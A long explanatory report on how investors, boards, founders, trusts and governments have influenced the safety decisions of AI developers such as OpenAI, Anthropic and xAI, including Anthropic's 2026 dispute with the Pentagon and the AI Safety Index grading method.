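When companies with attentive investors do well, the investors may have improved them or may have picked good ones. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend's *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* separates the two explanations by studying new airline routes. A new route can shorten the trip between a venture firm and a company it has already invested in, so the partners can visit more often. If investors only pick good companies, the new route should make no difference to the company.

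The study covers 22,986 American companies and their 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. The lead investor is the one that has backed the company longest and is usually the most involved. New airline routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of investor and company by an average of 126 minutes, which can save a night away. Bernstein and his co-authors also surveyed 306 venture investors, and almost 90% agreed they would visit a company more often if a direct flight opened.

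After a new airline route opened, companies produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The probability of a stock market listing rose by 1.0%, and the probability of any successful exit rose by 1.4%. A booming city might attract both airlines and inventors, so the researchers controlled for each year's conditions in the investor's city and in the company's. The results also held for routes that opened only because two airlines had merged or an airline had built a new hub. Most of the effect came from lead investors.

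This is good evidence that investors influence companies after they invest, and can do so through ordinary contact, without a veto or a vote. But the changes were modest, and any investor would want them for financial reasons. A partner who considers safety testing a waste of time could presumably say so on the same visits, but nobody has measured whether founders listen. The importance of lead investors also suggests that a small shareholder, such as Founders Fund at Anthropic, has little of this influence.

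In public companies, shareholders can express their beliefs by voting. Bolton, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investor ideology*, studied how large institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds voted in fiscal year 2012. They used W-NOMINATE, a method political scientists developed to place legislators on a left–right scale. Each investor gets one position on the scale, and each proposal gets two, one for the outcome if it passes and one for the outcome if it fails. The method assumes that investors usually vote for the outcome closer to their own position, and searches for the positions that best reproduce the actual votes.

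Suppose a pension fund stands at −0.7 and a mutual fund at 0.6. A proposal to make a company report its carbon emissions is at −0.5 if it passes and 0.3 if it fails. The pension fund is 0.2 from passage and 1.0 from failure, so it probably votes yes. The mutual fund is 1.1 from passage and 0.3 from failure, so it probably votes no. The researchers don't have to decide in advance which proposals are left-wing, because the scale comes from which investors vote together.

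*How institutional investors' shareholder voting reflects their ideologies and values*, the researchers' summary in VoxEU, places investors on a left-right scale based on their votes. Most public pension funds were on the left and supported social and environmental proposals, a few "money-conscious" mutual fund families were on the right, and the largest asset managers were in the center. A second scale separated investors who like to discipline managers from those who usually support them.

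Institutional investors therefore differ in consistent ways that resemble ideology, but the right-hand end of this scale mostly reflects a concern for returns and doesn't correspond to Thiel's or Andreessen's politics. A pension fund may also be following its members' wishes, in which case its vote reveals little about its managers' own beliefs. Bolton and colleagues studied companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American listed companies. Outside shareholders can often win a vote at these companies, but they usually can't at the leading AI developers.

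### How OpenAI's funders got leverage without votes

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, about $38 million of which came from Elon Musk. Emails that became evidence in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that in 2017, when the founders were planning a for-profit company, Musk wanted control of it. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that this could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying a nonprofit, and he left the board in early 2018.

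Musk sincerely feared that Google would reach AGI first, and he had said so for years. But this fear led him to seek control for himself, which a purely self-interested funder might also have done. His threat failed because OpenAI found a richer backer.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Its executives' emails give an unusually direct view of an investor's reasons. In a 2018 email that also came out in the Musk case, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, doubted that OpenAI's donors had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit company. In a 2019 email, made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, he told his superiors that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in AI. Microsoft then invested in OpenAI. Scott had noticed the ideological problem,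 but the ideology was the donors' rather than Microsoft's, and competition with Google mattered more.

Microsoft and the venture firms that followed bought into a company under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI capped their returns and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation." None of them had the right to elect a director. In November 2023 they nevertheless helped to reverse the board's most important decision within days:

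1. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft heard minutes before the public did.
2. Over the weekend, Microsoft and several venture firms pressed the board to take him back.
3. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.
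4. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and some investors were asking lawyers whether they could sue the directors.
5. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Press reports from those days describe what the main investors wanted and how they could apply pressure:

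| Investor | Source of pressure | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI's computing, investment money it had not yet paid out, and jobs for the whole staff | Stability for products built on OpenAI's models, and a board that wouldn't surprise it again |
| Thrive Capital | A planned purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion | Altman's return, without which the purchase might have collapsed |
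| Khosla Ventures | Public support and an offer to fund Altman's next company | Altman back at OpenAI if possible |
| Other venture investors | A possible lawsuit | Protection for the value of their stakes |

The lawsuit was the weakest of these, because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission and the investors had agreed to that. The investors' money mattered largely through its effect on the staff. Microsoft's job offer was much stronger than the lawsuit because it let employees who might have hesitated to resign do so without losing their salaries or the computers they needed for research. The share purchase gave them a reason to want Altman back, because an employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares could lose most of that if the company collapsed.

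Vinod Khosla stated his beliefs most clearly. In an essay for The Information, he blamed the commitment of OpenAI's directors to effective altruism and argued that they could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. But his firm had been one of OpenAI's first venture investors, and with so much money at stake, he would probably have wanted Altman back whatever the directors believed. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into many of its products, which is enough to explain its conduct without ideology.

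According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review blamed Altman's firing on a loss of trust and not on worries about AI safety. The investors weren't fighting over a safety test either. The episode still matters for safety norms because the board was supposed to be able to stop the company if its work became dangerous. Later directors know that they could lose the staff and the largest investor if they remove the chief executive, even if they have the legal right to do so.

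Messages disclosed in Musk's lawsuit show that Nadella and his colleagues discussed possible members of the new board with Altman during the crisis. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while antitrust authorities were examining the partnership. Sutskever testified in the same case that the old board had considered a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. OpenAI's investors therefore had reason to fear a much larger change than a new chief executive.

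### Investors' conditions and the 2025 restructuring

After the crisis, OpenAI's new investors made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a more conventional company. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the change didn't happen within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if the change wasn't complete by the end of the year.

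The investors mainly wanted ordinary shares without a limit on profit. OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors had lower caps. Such a cap matters much more for a company that might become the most valuable in the world than for a small one.

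In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a typical public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no stated connection to AI safety, according to Not for Private Gain, a campaign against the plan. The plan would have removed both the nonprofit's control and the profit cap. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, not to object, because both supervise charities. In May 2025 it dropped the proposal to separate the nonprofit from the business, and it completed a revised plan that October.

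The states attached conditions to the revised plan:

- The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also sit on the company's board.
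- The nonprofit must warn the attorneys general 21 days before any restriction of its governance rights, and both it and the company must report to them regularly.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports the first and fourth of these. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes the reporting duties and adds that the attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritize safety.

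On paper, the second condition protects safety decisions from every investor, whether their aims are financial or political. In practice, a director can usually connect money with the mission, for example by arguing that OpenAI has to release a model early to stay ahead of a less careful rival, and that staying ahead is good for humanity. The directors would then have followed the rule and still made the same decision as a profit-seeking board. Much therefore depends on who the directors are, and many of them sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

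The safety committee also has to notice a problem before it can act. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses a new model and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, both sit only on the nonprofit's board. Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

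Microsoft gained more from its new agreement with OpenAI than a normal shareholder would. It ended up with about 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the nonprofit's 26%. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Under the earlier agreement, Microsoft would have lost access to new technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had built AGI. Now an independent panel of experts must confirm any such declaration. The board therefore lost a power it might have used to keep a dangerous model from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, although the new terms allow for safety guardrails.

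SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, often predicts machines far more intelligent than people. His enthusiasm may explain the size of his investment, but not the condition he set, which any investor with a capped return would have liked. Neither SoftBank's condition nor the one from 2024 concerned testing or release decisions. The safety terms came from state officials, and SoftBank paid the full amount anyway. Investors evidently preferred shares in a company with a strong safety committee to no shares, although they may have expected the committee to stop very few releases.

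### Anthropic's trust, founders and silent shareholders

At Anthropic, the founders and a trust hold most of the formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before its stock market listing, divides the shares into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
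| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

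Public shareholders' votes would matter if a majority of the founders couldn't agree, because the founders' share would then follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if public shareholders support a resolution by 60% to 40% and the founders are united against it, it fails by about 70% to 30%. If the founders are deadlocked, their votes also split 60% to 40% and it passes. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

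Before the listing, venture investors had one seat of their own on Anthropic's board. Preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, to fill it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an older version of the charter gave this director real bargaining power. Certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. Outsiders could not tell whether the list included anything about safety.

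The founders' new share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, and it went into effect, even though investors who wanted to impose their beliefs on the company would have had good reason to resist it. Most shareholders probably cared more about owning shares they could sell.

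The trustees hold no Anthropic equity and are independent of its investors, according to Anthropic (2026). They choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. The trust gets advance notice of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can influence a release only by advising the company and choosing directors. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring Anthropic to refer release decisions to the board.

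When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but critics saw it as a way for investors to remove the trust. The LessWrong post reported finding no such override in the company's charter and suggested that it might be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published that agreement with its other filings in October 2026.

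Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Outside investors are therefore not the main threat to it. Employees lose their voting shares if they join a competitor, so the people who could help weaken the trust are those who still work for the founders. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and a physicist.

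Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, can't vote on any of this. If they sell their shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally gain votes, but the founders keep the same majority. Amazon and Google's influence comes from their contracts. Google can make as much as $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, Rijo reports, though the targets are blacked out. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Broadcom, another chip company, will lend up to $42 billion toward the rent on its equipment, normally at 9% interest, rising to 13% during a breach.

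A revenue target, like any funding milestone, gives the developer a reason to hurry. Suppose Anthropic needs one more successful model to reach a target that unlocks $5 billion in funding. An extra month of testing would then delay both the sales and the funding.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much Anthropic needs the money. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale, while about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the following year. Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares in the private sale, which counted toward money they had already conditionally promised. In the short term, therefore, the listing made Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers' approval. But its total commitments were roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, so it still needs to grow very rapidly. Zinner cautions that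 the suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic tells investors on the first pages of the filing that its directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Investors who object to the duty can decline to buy the shares, so those who do buy have little basis for complaining later that Anthropic spent money on safety.

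Mowshowitz read the rest of the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company. In his view, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and what it is willing to give up for safety. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow its development alone. The company says it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic may be adjusting to what it thinks investors want. But lawyers edit such documents heavily, and competition would give Anthropic a reason not to slow down alone even without outside shareholders.

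### What cloud companies get for their money

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

The FTC found that the cloud companies received large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the developers' revenue. They also obtained various rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to be a developer's exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer has to spend $3 billion of it on that company's services, most of the money comes back as sales. The developer also builds its systems around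 one supplier, which makes switching expensive.

Cloud companies also got access to the developers' models and to technical and business information that others couldn't see, well beyond the accounts and annual budget that an ordinary venture investor receives. FTC staff worried that the partnerships could deprive other AI companies of computing power and skilled staff, and make it costly for developers to change suppliers. Their concerns were about competition, and they described no attempt by a cloud company to impose its politics.

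Rights of this kind have affected a safety procedure at least once. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to review important new models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described this to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account but later confirmed it. Microsoft could bypass the review without changing OpenAI's policy because it already had the model. It was in a hurry to compete with Google in search, and nothing suggests that anyone at the company objected to safety reviews on principle.

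### Founder control at xAI

Musk, who had failed to get control of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 and kept control of it. The company began as a Nevada public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, which removed a formal duty to the public. CNBC reported the change more than a year later, by which time xAI had raised billions of dollars from outside investors. None of them visibly protested, and many may not have known about the change.

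In March 2025 Musk merged xAI with his social network X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. He was on both sides of the deal. The price mattered to xAI's investors because they were taking on a heavily indebted social network, but Reuters reported that Musk hadn't asked for their approval. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes, so its public shareholders can't overrule him either.

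Investors had less leverage over xAI than its need for money would suggest, because they were competing to invest. Building data centers made it one of the most expensive startups in the world to run, but its January 2026 round raised $20 billion, compared with a target of $15 billion. Musk could also turn to his other companies, and SpaceX and Tesla each agreed to invest $2 billion.

Some investors in xAI, such as 1789 Capital, presumably liked Musk's promise of a less "woke" chatbot, while Gulf state funds and Nvidia had obvious commercial reasons to invest. Musk already wanted looser limits on what the chatbot could say, so none of them needed to press for that. An investor who wanted stricter limits had no votes with which to get them.

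## How Anthropic's investors acted in its dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Refusing put far more of the company's business at risk than its Pentagon contract was worth, so its investors had a clear financial reason to want a settlement, and several pushed for one. Anthropic kept both limits. The investors' reported complaints were mostly about how Dario Amodei had handled the Pentagon.

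### Two limits and "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon originally required the military to follow the same usage policy as any other customer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace that policy with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted two exceptions that would bar the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved in the decision.

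According to Axios, Amodei argued that AI wasn't yet good enough for such weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible. He didn't object to military work in general, and the armed forces had already used Claude in their operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Defense officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). If that were entirely true, the Pentagon would have given up nothing by agreeing to them. The two positions differ when something is legal but Anthropic would still call it mass surveillance. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of ten million phones. Under "all lawful purposes", it could ask Claude to work out where each owner lives, prays and spends the night, which Anthropic's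 limit would prohibit.

The actual talks resembled this example. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on February 27 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was on the phone proposing that Anthropic allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon hours later. Sam Altman said the deal also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected these principles. This suggests that OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic to rely on existing law, although the two companies described their limits in nearly the same words.

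### The designation and the courts

A supply-chain-risk designation keeps a company's products out of military contracts. The government had never applied one to an American business before. Hegseth went much further, announcing that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic. In *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called that language "flatly illegal". Legal experts also said the Pentagon couldn't stop contractors from investing in Anthropic, which mattered a great deal to Amazon and Google because both are contractors and investors.

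The main events were:

- February 24: Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.
- February 27: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.
- March 4: Anthropic received the formal letter. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would sue.
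- August 27: Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had retaliated unlawfully. She permanently blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains.
- September 25: A federal appeals panel in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.
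- October 13: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported.

The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to accept it because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

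### What shareholders stood to lose

The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so losing it would hardly have troubled an investor. The danger was to the rest of the revenue. At the start of March, Anthropic's sales were running at about $19 billion a year, and about 80% of its revenue came from businesses, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Losing about 1.3% of that roughly $15 billion in business revenue would cost as much as losing the whole contract.

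Some customers left or hesitated immediately. Ron Williams, whose startup Kindo makes software for security engineers, stopped using Claude to write code on the night of Hegseth's announcement, according to Upstarts Media's *A Startup's Guide To The Anthropic Vs. Pentagon Showdown*. Anthropic's executives said that a $15 million deal had stalled and that two financial firms were refusing to close deals worth $80 million without new terms, according to *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*. They estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and possibly billions if many contractors cut ties. Anthropic had a reason to choose high estimates, because they supported its case in court.

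Shareholders also cared about the company's valuation, which was $380 billion. If the dispute had lowered that by 5%, they would have lost $19 billion on paper, or 95 times the value of the contract.

But the refusal also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and Anthropic said more people signed up on the Monday after the announcement than on any earlier day. An investor who cared only about the value of their shares might therefore have preferred that Anthropic keep its limits and avoid the designation.

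### What the investors asked for

Reuters reported that two venture firms with stakes in Anthropic, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted its executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. According to Reuters' sources, these conversations were about avoiding a ban on all Pentagon contractors using Claude, and the investors repeated their support for Anthropic while asking it to find a way out of the dispute.

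The investors' main complaint was about Amodei's behavior. Some were frustrated that he had antagonized Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Some investors also thought he could no longer be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and the consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. Even a shareholder who didn't care about surveillance could accept that argument, since Anthropic's value depends heavily on researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire.

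Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* that on March 5, the day after Reuters published this, Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked internal memo. He kept the limits. The investors may have persuaded him to be more polite, but he had reason enough to apologize without them, since the harsh memo was in the newspapers and he had a negotiation to save.

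Most large shareholders said nothing in public. Albergotti reported that Anthropic came up at a meeting between Jassy and Hegseth, and that Jassy declined to take its side. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse with the administration. Another said that Anthropic had asked for silence, which makes it hard to read the silence as disapproval. Amazon had its own reasons for caution. It is a military contractor, and Anthropic had provided its services for classified work through Amazon's cloud. Amazon also needed Anthropic to survive because Anthropic was the largest user of its Trainium AI chips.

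Not all of Anthropic's investors stayed silent. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, wrote to Hegseth on March 4 that it was concerned about reports of a designation. The letter didn't name Anthropic, so members could support it without openly defending a company the president had just attacked. Microsoft went further and asked a federal court to temporarily block the designation. It had announced plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it built Anthropic's products into technology it sold to the military, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Backs Anthropic in Court Battle Against Pentagon's National Security Label*. The investor that gave Anthropic the strongest public support therefore also stood to lose military sales because of the designation.

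Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Google is an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI is a competitor, but the employees did not speak for either company.

Anthropic had roughly 270 other shareholders besides its largest ones, and Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested. They disagreed with each other:

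- J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two limits but said one had to be realistic about adversaries who were developing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. He expected little harm to the business.
- Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position.
- Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.
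- Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital praised Amodei in an Italian newsletter as a kind of champion of ethics.

Hable's remark is the clearest sign of ideological commitment in these reports, because he said he would accept a loss. Russell's comment is also about more than money, since he had reservations even though he thought the contract hardly mattered financially. But six people are a tiny sample, some of them had invested only through intermediary vehicles, and one had recently sold. Investors with small stakes can speak freely partly because neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon needs to listen to them.

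### Founders Fund and the political right

Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, which had reportedly bought its stake that same month, was a plausible candidate among the large shareholders to attack the limits on political grounds. But Reuters, Albergotti and Mathews don't mention the firm in their accounts of what investors did. It may have stayed out of the dispute, or it may have acted without reporters finding out.

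Founders Fund's interests were also mixed. It owned shares in OpenAI, which gained from the dispute, and in the weapons maker Anduril. Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, used Anthropic's models in its Pentagon software, and Reuters reported that Palantir faced a challenge in removing them. Thiel's beliefs don't clearly favor either side. His fear of a government that nobody can escape gives him a reason to sympathize with a company that won't help a government watch its citizens.

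Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, backed the designation and said he would have reacted even more forcefully, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Luckey is politically close to Thiel, but there is no sign that he owned Anthropic shares. He was also defending the Pentagon, an important Anduril customer. David Sacks, another venture investor on the right, had been attacking Anthropic for months before the ultimatum, but as a government official. The harshest known criticism of Anthropic from politically aligned investors and founders therefore came from people who were not shareholders.

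### Jassy's calls to Washington in June

Three months later, Jassy's name came up in a second conflict between Anthropic and the government, this time over safeguards against hacking rather than the two limits. On June 9, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 with protections meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting around those protections, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

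*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On June 11, Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call they had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that models from other companies worried him too. On June 12, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, then banned it from making Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 available to any foreign national without approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

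The description of the June 11 call comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to make it sound innocent. Jassy probably did not cause the order alone. GeekWire, citing Axios, reported that at least five companies raised concerns before the order, and the National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before the release. Trust had already suffered because the government suspected that a South Korean company with access to Mythos had ties to China.

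People also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. Andrew Morris, founder of the cybersecurity firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the model had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this information was far from dangerous.

If Jassy was pressing for anything, it was more caution, the opposite of what critics expect from investors who want growth. The order also threatened Amazon's own investment. Amazon had put about $13 billion into Anthropic, with plans for up to $20 billion more, and its stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper that spring, according to Fortune (2026). But Amazon also sells AI that competes with Anthropic's, and governments are among its largest customers. Even without any political belief, a cloud company that puts its relationship with the government first might well have declined to defend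 Anthropic in one meeting and passed on a security finding in another, as Amazon did.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, yet Jassy's calls helped to take two models off the market within two days. Amazon could do this because it tested the model and the government listened to it. Another large technology company with the same finding could have made the same calls without owning any shares in Anthropic.

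### How much the pressure achieved

Anthropic kept both limits. In emails that a court released in the summer, Amodei held the same position throughout his exchanges with Michael, according to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still refusing to drop the limits in October, when it warned in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

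Anthropic's limits now govern much less military work. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest within weeks. A presidential memo in June had also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on. An AI developer can keep its rules under this sort of pressure and still have little effect on what the customer does with another company's model.

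Investors had little formal power to force Anthropic to back down, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust held most of it. They could still have withheld new funding, but by June the company had closed a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion, more than double the February figure. The round is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's refusal to back down didn't stop it from raising money. It is weaker evidence that investors approved of the refusal, because the company's extremely fast sales growth gave them another reason to invest.

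The investors' pressure on Amodei to settle is weak evidence of what they believed. An investor who thought the armed forces should decide how to use the tools they buy would have urged him to settle, but so would one worried only about sales to banks. Their advice would differ if the government offered to withdraw the designation and let the limits stand, because that would satisfy the investor worried about sales but not the other. Reuters' sources described investors trying to prevent the contractor ban, which fits the concern about sales better. But an investor who disliked the limits for political reasons would also have had good reason to talk about sales, because Amodei was more likely to listen to that argument.

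Private conversations could still change this account. Nobody has published what the investors who contacted the administration offered or asked for, and Reuters relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to look supportive of both the company and the government. An investor could have threatened to stay out of Anthropic's next funding round, then joined it when the threat failed. That would have been an attempt at influence, but it would not show in Anthropic's policies. The released emails can't rule this out because they are between Amodei and a Pentagon official.

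## Do companies' safety records follow their investors' politics?

Anthropic's investors wanted a settlement with the Pentagon and didn't get one, but one dispute can't show whether developers with different owners generally treat safety differently. Published safety ratings, which allow a rough comparison, provide little evidence that safety records follow investors' politics, mainly because the same funds own shares in some of the best-rated and worst-rated companies. When companies changed their safety norms, the visible pressure came mostly from courts, regulators, payment companies and competitors.

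### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July edition rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and press reports up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators.

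Each letter grade stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. If three experts give a company B (3.0), C+ (2.3) and C (2.0) in one domain, its score there is the average, 2.43. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The institute appears to round down when it turns scores back into letters, so the scores are a better guide than the letters. OpenAI's 2.28 became a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, and xAI would have avoided an F if it had scored 0.05 higher.

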